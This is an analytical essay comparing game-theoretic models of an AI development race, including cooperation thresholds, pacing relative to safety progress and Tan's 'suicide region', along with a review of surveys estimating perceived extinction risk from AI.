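The formulas above also apply to unequal states. Roussel and colleagues write the capability gap as Δ (delta) and set the frontrunner's odds of winning at e^(Δ/σ) if both states behave alike. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives the frontrunner a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.2 gives it 88%. As the gap grows, the laggard's thresholds rise and the frontrunner's fall, because the thresholds depend on how much a state can still raise its chance of winning, and the frontrunner gains little by going faster.

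Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four kinds of strategic world. In Preemption, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, so the game is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The next table gives the equilibria their formulas imply at W = 1 and σ = 0.1 for different values of C.

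| Frontrunner's chance if both behave alike | Only mutual racing | Racing or pausing together | Only the laggard races | Only mutual pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (gap of 0.1) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (gap of 0.2) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the bottom row, if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, only the laggard races. If both pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.12. Racing alone raises its chance to 38% and its expected payoff to 0.21, even after subtracting the risk of catastrophe. This cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. The frontrunner still expects 0.51 if it pauses and only 0.45 if it races too, because it is likely to win and racing would add a 15% risk of catastrophe to its victory.

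The frontrunner holds back while the laggard races only when the frontrunner has a large lead. At σ = 0.1, its unilateral threshold is below the laggard's cooperation threshold only if it has at least a 79% chance of winning an equal contest. With a smaller lead, it races if the laggard does.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that a moderate lead makes restraint harder than parity does, although they write that preemption dominates near parity, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. With no gap, a joint pause is stable if a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning, the ratio must be 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain from a sprint and the frontrunner isn't far enough ahead to ignore it. The range in which only racing is stable is widest when the frontrunner's chance is 79%, where it extends to a ratio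 of about 3.1, and it shrinks as the lead grows further.

A large lead can also remove the need for the rivals to trust each other. In the bottom row, if the catastrophe has a cost above 3.6, the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can work this out, and its best choice is then to pause too. The example's catastrophe, with a cost of 4, falls in that range, although it produces a stag hunt between equals.

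All of this assumes that a joint pause preserves the frontrunner's lead. In the LessWrong post, a joint pause erases the lead and is worth 0 to both sides, however far ahead one of them is. The cooperation threshold is still 10% for each side, but a side with an 88% chance of winning prefers a race to a joint pause whenever the risk is below about 8%, so it would have no reason to sign a treaty. Game theorists call a game in which both sides prefer mutual racing Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that is a Deadlock for two equal players before counting the risk that unsafe players lose everything. Two players who always act safely can expect a total of 59, and two who always act unsafely can expect 68. They are better off acting safely together only once the risk of losing everything is above 13%.

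The terms of a pause can therefore matter as much to a frontrunner as the danger. A pause that lets the laggard catch up resembles the LessWrong model, while one that holds both sides in place resembles the model of Roussel and colleagues.

### Which assumptions change the answer

The models' results are in different units, so the last table converts them to threshold probabilities of catastrophe for two equal sides, using the example's payoffs. The rows based on Roussel and colleagues fix the speed advantage at the level gained by cutting safety to 0.85 and vary only the risk. The last row also gives the loser a payoff worth 0.3 of a safe win on their scale.

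| Model | Chance of winning by racing alone | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | 100% | 10% | none |
| The same, if a loser's uncontrolled AI always causes catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 11% |
| Abraham and colleagues, x = 0.25 | 75% | 5% | none |
| The same, if only the winner's conduct sets the risk | 75% | 7% | 17% |
| Roussel and colleagues, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 8% | 26% |
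| The same, σ = 0.2 | 68% | 5% | 10% |
| The same, σ = 0.1, W = 0.7 | 82% | 5% | 20% |

The cooperation threshold depends mostly on what a side gains by racing alone. The threshold is 10% when racing alone guarantees victory, and it falls as victory becomes less certain. It also falls if losing is less bad, but only in models where someone wins after a joint pause.

A unilateral threshold exists only if a side's own racing adds danger when its rival is already racing. In the LessWrong post and in the model of Abraham and colleagues, it adds none, so no threshold exists. Racing does add danger if the loser's AI is dangerous or if a careful winner would have built a safe system. The threshold then ranges from 10% to 26% in the table, depending on how often a side that holds back would still win.

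Fixing the speed advantage departs from the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state can go faster only by cutting safety, so a small risk brings only a little speed. In their model, with σ = 0.1 and the example's payoffs, a state never gains by racing against a paused rival, whether the risk is 1% or 15%. The 8% in the table applies if racing also brings speed from other sources, such as more computing power.

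The size of the catastrophe matters more for mutual restraint than any of these modelling choices. Changing its payoff from −9 to −99 lowers every cooperation threshold in the table to 1% or less, whereas the thresholds differ between models by at most a factor of two. But in the two models without a unilateral threshold, a side that expects its rival to race will race too, however bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

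## Calculating the threshold when the race unfolds over time

In the models so far, each side chooses only once, but real developers choose again every few months. They can watch a rival, speed up when it speeds up, and resume after a pause. A side that breaks a joint pause therefore has to expect its rival to respond, which makes breaking it less attractive. But capabilities also build up over time, and a race can go so far that stopping no longer removes much of the danger.

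A race that lasts for years also needs a different measure of danger, the hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe may strike per unit of time. A constant hazard of 0.1 per year means a 10% chance of catastrophe within one year, 39% within five and 63% within ten. Comparing a hazard with the example's 10% threshold therefore requires specifying how long the race will last.

### When any round might bring AGI

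Abraham and colleagues extend their single-decision model to a series of rounds. In each round, both countries choose the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives in that round and the game ends with the payoffs of the single-decision model, including the shared cost c if either country accelerated. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, each country collects an interim return from the less advanced AI it already has, and both choose again.

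Let C be the interim return to each country when both keep to the baseline, F the return to a country that accelerates alone, and D the return to each when both accelerate. If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, the joint baseline is an equilibrium when

c > (0.5 − x)W + (F − C) × p/(1 − p).

The first term is the threshold from the single decision, where W is the winner's advantage and x is the slower country's chance of coming first. The second is what a country gains by accelerating alone before AGI arrives, since p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before it does. Abraham and colleagues write that cooperation is easier when p is high, but this follows from the formula only if the baseline has a higher payoff than acceleration in the meantime. If faster development brings better products sooner, a long wait for AGI makes restraint harder.

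Restraint becomes easier when the countries can react to each other. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A cheating country is now ahead for only one round, and that helps it come first only if AGI happens to arrive in that round. The joint baseline holds when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)W + p(F − D) + (D − C) × p/(1 − p).

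The next table shows how large the shared cost must be if W is 2 (as in the example), x is 0.25, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round.

| Interim returns | Each country keeps one pace | Acceleration triggers acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The same at either pace | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 higher per round for a country that accelerates | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Dividing these values by 9, the loss from catastrophe in the example, gives rough probabilities from about half a percent to 11%. When acceleration earns nothing extra before AGI, the threat of a race reduces the threshold to a tenth of its former value. But an extra return of only 0.05 per round, earned for nine rounds on average, cancels the reduction, because the race that follows as punishment is itself profitable.

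The threat also depends on neither country knowing which round will be the last. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both countries would accelerate in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Another limitation is that leads do not accumulate in this model, so a country that has accelerated for ten rounds has no better chance of coming first in the eleventh than one that has just started.

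### Developing faster than safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, leads do last. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0, a full pause, and 1, the fastest possible. Capability is the sum of past speeds, so a firm that develops at full speed for a year adds one unit. Safety, which covers both technical research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Both firms then face a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety catches up.

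Restraint here means pacing, or developing AI no faster than safety advances. Each firm's profit grows at α (alpha) times its own speed and shrinks at β (beta) times its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when both race. A catastrophe permanently ends all profits, and development costs nothing.

In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ (lambda) anywhere above the safety level. Suppose the two firms are tied exactly at that level. If they pace together, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger. If they race together, their profits grow at α − β, but the hazard starts at once. A stream of profit that grows at a steady rate is worth its current level divided by the discount rate r minus the growth rate, and a hazard reduces this value just as a higher discount rate would. So, for each unit of current profit,

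pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Racing is worth more when λ is less than

(1 − g)(α − β),

which is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. The discount rate cancels out. Below this lower cutoff, joint pacing cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the racing value by itself. Its rival cannot go faster than speed 1, so the firm that races never falls behind.

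Above the lower cutoff, the firms can pace together if each expects the other to respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that breaks away therefore never builds a valuable lead, and it gets no more than it would from a joint race. If its rival kept pacing regardless, the cheater's profits would grow faster by (1 − g)α, and cheating would be profitable at any hazard below that rate. The expected response therefore lowers the cooperation threshold from (1 − g)α to (1 − g)(α − β).

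The expression (1 − g)α is also the upper cutoff, above which racing at all times stops being an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is at the safety level and slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader races too, its profits grow at α − β and it faces the hazard λ. If it paces, its profits grow at only gα − β, but there is no danger until the rival catches up. When λ exceeds the difference, (1 − g)α, the leader does better to pace until then. A firm already tied with such a rival gains nothing by slowing, because the rival would still push capabilities above the safety level. The upper cutoff is therefore a unilateral threshold only for a firm with a lead.

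For α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs produce these ranges.

| Speed of safety (g) | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |
| 0.9 | hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.2 |

If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of catastrophe within the first year of racing, and a hazard of 0.1 means 10%. The cutoffs at g = 0.5 are high because the assumed profits grow quickly. With these values, two racing firms each multiply their profits by 2.7 every year, and a firm whose rival stands still multiplies its own by 7.4. If α and β were a quarter as large, the cutoffs would be too.

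The middle range resembles a stag hunt, and it is wide when a firm's gains come mostly from its rival's losses. At g = 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.8 lowers the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the upper cutoff at 1. When rivalry is fierce, the firms gain little by both racing, so a small hazard is enough to make pacing preferable. In the single-decision models, by contrast, a larger winner's advantage made restraint harder to sustain or left its threshold unchanged, because the rival could not respond.

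### What patience and safety progress change

A catastrophe in this model costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to society would be easier to hold to pacing. A small extension shows how much this matters. Suppose that a catastrophe costs a firm its profits and also a further loss m times as large as the value of a paced future, and that this loss grows in step with joint profits. The lower cutoff is then

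(1 − g)(α − β)/(1 + m).

With m = 9, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 at g = 0.5.

The danger may also grow as capabilities move further beyond safety. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh compare the two cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the growing hazard. In one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the hazard rises by 6.4 for each unit of capability above safety. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. If the discount rate were 2 and the dangers were the same, the effective hazard would be 1.12, above the upper cutoff of 1. More patient firms give more weight to the worst danger, which comes late in the race.

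When the danger grows in this way, faster safety progress has two opposite effects on the incentive to pace. It lets pacing firms develop faster, so they give up less, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the net effect either favours pacing or is neutral.

With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1, but with a growing hazard they stay above zero. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, pacing is possible at g = 0.5 if the hazard rises by about 2.9 or more per unit of capability above safety, and a race is ruled out above about 7.5. As g approaches 1, these cutoffs fall only to 2 and 4. If the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit, safety research cannot rule out a race unless it advances as fast as the firms do.

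### Why a race far ahead of safety may not stop

A pause in this model stops further development but does not make existing systems safer. The firms give up growth during the pause and remain exposed to the danger until safety catches up. If their systems are far enough ahead of safety, the firms expect to lose more by waiting than they would gain from reaching safety, so they keep racing.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.8 and a discount rate of 1.5 per year, two tied firms at the safety level would rather pace than race. If they are already above that level, they prefer to wait only if safety will catch up within about 12 weeks. Because safety moves at half their top speed, it needs as long to catch up as the firms spent racing from the safety level. If they raced for more than about 12 weeks, neither would want to pause, even if it were certain that the other would pause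 too.

Firms will accept a longer wait when the hazard is higher, but there is still a limit. At a hazard of 2, well inside the range where only pacing is an equilibrium from the safety level, they would wait about 27 weeks. The label "only pacing" can therefore mislead, because firms following the strategy that survives in that range still race when safety is far behind. A firm ahead of both safety and its rival may also race a little further before it pauses, because a larger lead earns it more while the rival catches up.

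Faster safety research helps more here than it does with the cutoffs. At g = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.8, the firms would accept a wait of about 29 weeks, and they would have to race for roughly five years to get that far ahead of safety research. When safety research nearly keeps up, an agreement to pause loses its appeal much later in the race.

The result also depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that it comes only from pushing the technology further. A halt then ends the danger at once, and the firms keep the profits from what they have built. But the model also assumes that a firm that stops can never resume, that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that the hazard does not fall as they advance.

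Under these conditions, the firms stop racing no later than when the hazard equals the percentage gain in profit that a firm makes from its own progress when its rival is level with it. Beyond that point, even a firm racing alone would stop, because further progress would not be worth the danger. Each firm knows this, so it can stop first without fearing that the other will carry on. In one example, a firm whose rival had never advanced would stop when the hazard reached 0.43, but competition can push the hazard to 0.8 before the firms stop.

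With the profits from the pacing model, this stopping point is a hazard of α, the upper cutoff for g = 0. If α is 2 and β is 1, the firms race until the hazard reaches 2, even though both would gain from halting together at any hazard above 1. An earlier joint halt fails because a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish a rival that continues. Firms that can resume may restrain each other once the hazard reaches 1, but they may also keep racing in a range where firms facing permanent stops would have to weigh only their own gain. The option to resume therefore makes an early pause easier to sustain, but it also makes the pause weaker evidence of a firm's intentions.

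### Why the loss can cancel out

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a model of the last stage of the race, when either side can deploy AGI. The leader is whoever deploys first, and the follower is the other side. If the AGI is worth V, the follower gets a share S of it and the leader gets the rest, minus the leader's investment cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π (pi), which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both sides lose D. Their expected payoffs are

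leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I, which contains no D. A side that compares leading with following will therefore deploy as soon as V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π),

however terrible a catastrophe would be. Deployment becomes profitable in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to exceed

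(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this range, each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if the other side deploys first.

In the example, the value of a safe win, V, is 1, and the loss from catastrophe is 9. The chance of safety is 80%, the investment is 0.1, and the follower gets no share of the win. The leader expects −1.1 and the follower −1.8, so each side prefers to lead. The suicide region runs from a V of about 0.13 to 2.4. If the loss were 99, it would run from 0.13 to nearly 25. Two of the paper's proofs contain algebraic slips, one in the condition for the region to exist and the other in the sign of its growth, but the two thresholds support the claim that the region widens as the loss grows.

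The loss matters again if a side thinks one AGI would be safer than the other, and it may then make the race worse. Suppose a side believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with only 70%. Deploying first then also lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 when the loss is 9. That side would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this advantage a saviour premium. If the two probabilities were exchanged, so that the side trusted its rival's safety work more than its own, it would be 0.3 better off letting the rival go first.

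### What the cancellation leaves out

Tan compares only two outcomes, deploying first and having the rival deploy first, so somebody deploys now in either case. The next table adds the case in which neither side deploys, worth 0 as in the example, with each side having an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

| Chance of safety 80% | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −1.8, −1.1 |
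| A deploys | −1.1, −1.8 | −1.45, −1.45 |

This is a stag hunt. If B is going to wait, A gets 0 by waiting and −1.1 by deploying, and the size of the catastrophe is what keeps A from deploying. The risk at which deployment stops being profitable in itself is therefore also the cooperation threshold. It equals (V − I)/(V + D), which is 9% with these numbers, compared with 10% in the example, where investment costs nothing. Within the suicide region, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it.

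The pessimistic conclusion depends on what each side expects the other to do. If each expects its rival to accelerate by default, as Tan assumes, the reasoning is sound, and it matches the single-decision models in which a second racer adds no danger. But fear of catastrophe could still affect whether either side would break a joint pause.

Tan's comparison with nuclear war supports the same conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a side that does not attack survives because the threat of retaliation deters its opponent, and the threshold for a first strike rises with the damage from a war. That threshold has the same formula as the one for profitable deployment when second place is worth nothing. The follower's payoff is zero in the nuclear case because nobody attacks, and it would also be zero in the AGI case if nobody deployed. The remaining difference, which Hunter Ash pointed out, is that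 a side holding back from AGI cannot retaliate.

The assumption that second place is worth nothing has a limited effect. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out for any value of S, because it hits both sides equally. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the lower end of the suicide region only from 0.13 to 0.25. In the example, a side that expects its rival to deploy would stop trying to go first only if second place were worth about 44% of the total, which is almost an equal share. One of the remedies Tan proposes is a treaty that shares the benefits this widely.

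Irreversible deployment matters more, because the game ends before the follower can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that pulls ahead soon has a rival racing after it, and the prospect of that response can deter it from pulling ahead at all. That deterrent disappears if a single deployment decides the race. Irreversibility alone does not rule out restraint, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms cannot restart after stopping, but those that can see each other stop will do so when the danger is great enough.

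Waiting can also be worth more than 0 in Tan's model, because safety improves with time. Suppose research halves the remaining risk every year. Two sides facing a 20% risk would then have to wait together for about 14 months to bring it down to 9%, where deploying would no longer have a negative expected payoff. Each side gets this improvement only if both wait.

### Where each model fits

The pacing model fits companies that earn money from each new generation of AI, can see roughly how capable their competitors are, and can catch up after falling behind. The model has no finish line, so a lead has value only while it lasts. A state that expects the first AGI to bring permanent dominance would not see the race that way, and might value a few months' lead at the right moment more than all the profits before it.

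Tan's model fits the moment when a side can deploy a decisive system, believes its rival is about to do so, and would have no time to respond. Further from that point, the model's own assumptions lead to a different result. Tan expects that a leader whose monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy would go back to weighing the value of AGI against its risks. But a side that sees its rival close to deployment might rush out an unsafe system.

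In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, when acceleration earns nothing extra, the shared cost needed to support restraint is 0.05 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. It is 0.25 at 50%, and it rises towards 0.5, the threshold for a single decision, as the chance approaches certainty. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance fixed throughout each game and leave a changing one to future work, so these figures only compare separate cases. Still, they suggest that the threat of a renewed race supports restraint most while AGI is some way off, and that a pause becomes harder to sustain by threats alone as the final decision approaches.

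In these models, two sides with the same estimate of risk can also reach opposite conclusions. One may believe it could still respond if its rival broke a pause, while the other may think a single breakthrough would settle the race. At a hazard in the middle range, the first would agree to pace. The second would see itself in the suicide region and would deploy first unless it had good reason to believe its rival would wait.

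## Measuring how much risk the racers perceive

A threshold of 10% is useful only if we know how much risk the leaders on each side think racing adds. Researchers, pollsters and journalists have collected many estimates of the danger from AI, but few of how much racing adds to it.

### What a usable estimate contains

To compare a risk estimate with a threshold, an analyst needs to know what the respondent counts as a catastrophe and by what date it would have to happen. The respondent has to give two probabilities, one if the race continues and one if both sides hold back, because the added risk of racing is the difference between them. The respondent should also be someone who decides whether to race.

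Suppose a minister assumes the race will continue and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 20%. If she thinks a joint pause would leave the chance at 18%, racing adds only 2 percentage points. If she thinks a pause would cut it to 5%, racing adds 15. In the running example, racing against a paused rival at a risk of 20% is worth −1. A joint pause is worth −1.62 if it leaves a risk of 18%, so she should race. It is worth −0.45 if it leaves a risk of 5%, so she should hold back if her rival does.

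An overall estimate of risk may also depend on a guess about whether governments will restrain the race. Someone who says 20% may expect a risk of 35% if the race continues and 5% under restraint, and think the two equally likely. Racing then adds 30 percentage points. If this person becomes more confident that governments will step in, their overall estimate falls, even though they think racing is as dangerous as before.

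### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has the longest series of estimates, having surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

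AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses and received answers from about 10%. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

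The median happens to equal the example's threshold, but the general question sets no date and does not separate racing from restraint. Other answers in the survey suggest that these omissions matter. AI Impacts also asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. If the people who answered the two questions held similar views, at least a third of those who put the risk at 10% or more did not want slower progress. The survey doesn't show why. They may value the benefits of AI highly, or they may think that slowing down would remove little of the danger.

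Few of these respondents make decisions about the race. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, which have published less and less in the venues it draws on. Those staff may well hold different views from the respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities.

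### The closest thing to an estimate of added risk

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, AI progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

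| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The gap is 8 points over the century but less than 1 point by 2030, so a leader who looks only a few years ahead would see almost no added risk in these forecasts. Even 8 points is slightly too small a gap to make a pause the better choice in the running example, where racing alone at a risk of 10% is worth 0 and a pause that leaves a risk of 2% is worth −0.18. But if catastrophe were worth −12 instead of −9, the pause would be better, at −0.24 compared with −0.3 for racing.

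Restraint would probably change the risk by less than the 8 points between the rapid and slow scenarios. Those scenarios describe how fast AI improves, and it could improve slowly during a race for technical reasons or quickly under careful supervision. Suppose rapid progress has a 60% chance if the race continues and a 20% chance under restraint, with slow progress otherwise. On the experts' median figures, racing would then add 3.2 points to the risk by 2100. The experts' written reasons support some connection between speed and danger. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt, though they disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as many as 10% of people.

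The MIT AI Risk Initiative also collected conditional estimates. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces further safeguards. Calculating how much those safeguards would reduce the risk also requires the experts' estimate with them in place. The experts' definition of catastrophe was also much milder, requiring only more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. Few governments would consider a $100 billion loss nine times as bad as winning the AGI race is good.

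### What company heads and political leaders have said

The leaders of AI companies have mostly been vaguer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, have each put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero", but both have criticised quoting such probabilities. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%.

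Some current and former employees of AI companies have been more specific about the risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, unless governments regulate AI or developers coordinate a slowdown.

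Williams made his estimate conditional, as the threshold requires, but the reported figure covers only the race and not a joint pause. With the example's payoffs, racing alone at a 70% risk is worth −6, so a joint pause would be better if it brought the risk below about 67%. At risks this high, even a pause that lowers the risk only slightly is worthwhile.

Public statements are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese presidents believe. Donald Trump has emphasised the importance of beating China, according to *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), an article from TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. In a speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Chinese researchers, including Ya-Qin Zhang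 of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These statements show that leaders and experts in both countries acknowledge the danger, but they contain no probabilities.

Leaders may also shape their public statements to suit an audience. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Sceptics suspect that leaders exaggerate the danger, because talk of doom could bring regulation that favours large companies over small ones. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has encouraged people to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí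 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The race gives leaders reasons to distort in both directions, since sounding alarmed may persuade a rival to stop and sounding calm may convince it that resistance is pointless. An analyst therefore can't correct for the distortion by raising or lowering every public estimate.

### What the public believes

Voters' opinions affect what elected leaders gain from racing or pausing. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. One person may call a 10% chance "somewhat likely" while another reserves the phrase for 60%, so the poll cannot show how many Americans put the risk above any particular threshold.

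CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. According to NDTV, 65% of Americans in an AI Policy Institute survey said that US companies should pace AI development even if China does not agree to a common speed. This comes close to asking whether the public's perceived risk is above its unilateral threshold. But the respondents did not say how much risk they saw or how much of a lead they would give up, and a slower pace is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

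### Probability and severity

The threshold depends partly on how bad a leader thinks a catastrophe would be, so even a perfect estimate of the added risk isn't enough to determine what the leader should do. If racing adds 15 percentage points of risk, a leader with the example's payoffs should prefer a joint pause, while one who fears catastrophe much less should race.

The survey questions combine outcomes that respondents may judge very differently. "Severe disempowerment" might mean a future in which machines treat people well but make all the important decisions. Some leaders would consider that almost as bad as extinction, and others might prefer it to domination by a foreign rival.

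Questions about concern mix probability with severity. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46% did about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio reports a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone can worry most about misinformation because it is already happening and still see a 10% chance of extinction. We can't tell from their main concern how likely they think extinction is or how much they would give up to avoid it.

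Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from racing at 15%, but their support for that figure is weak. They cite a median estimate of about 5% for extinction, the 38% to 51% of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, and an older survey that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The 38% to 51% is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the risk. The 31% includes outcomes that fall well short of catastrophe. The model's 15% is the risk if a state that raced wins, whereas the surveys asked about AI in general.

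### How wording and selection change the answers

Small changes in a survey question can change the answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

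Changing a survey question sometimes makes no difference to the answers, even when it should. When AI Impacts added a 100-year limit to its extinction question in 2023, the typical answer stayed at 5%, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. Respondents may have thought that any catastrophe would happen within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

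The choice of respondents matters even more. The next table compares four groups' median answers to similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Respondents | When they answered | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had published in leading venues | 2023 | 5% |
| AI researchers who had published in leading venues | December 2024 | 10% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential security | February 2026 | 25% |
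| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | by early 2026 | between 40% and 60% |

The summit brought together leading figures in AI safety. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their shared views and given them reading that promoted some of those views. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also notes that the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to picture a world without restraint.

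Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the AI Impacts survey frames its question. Another objection is that the predicted event is too vague to test. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A precise definition and a date would answer part of her objection but do not produce agreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate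 it.

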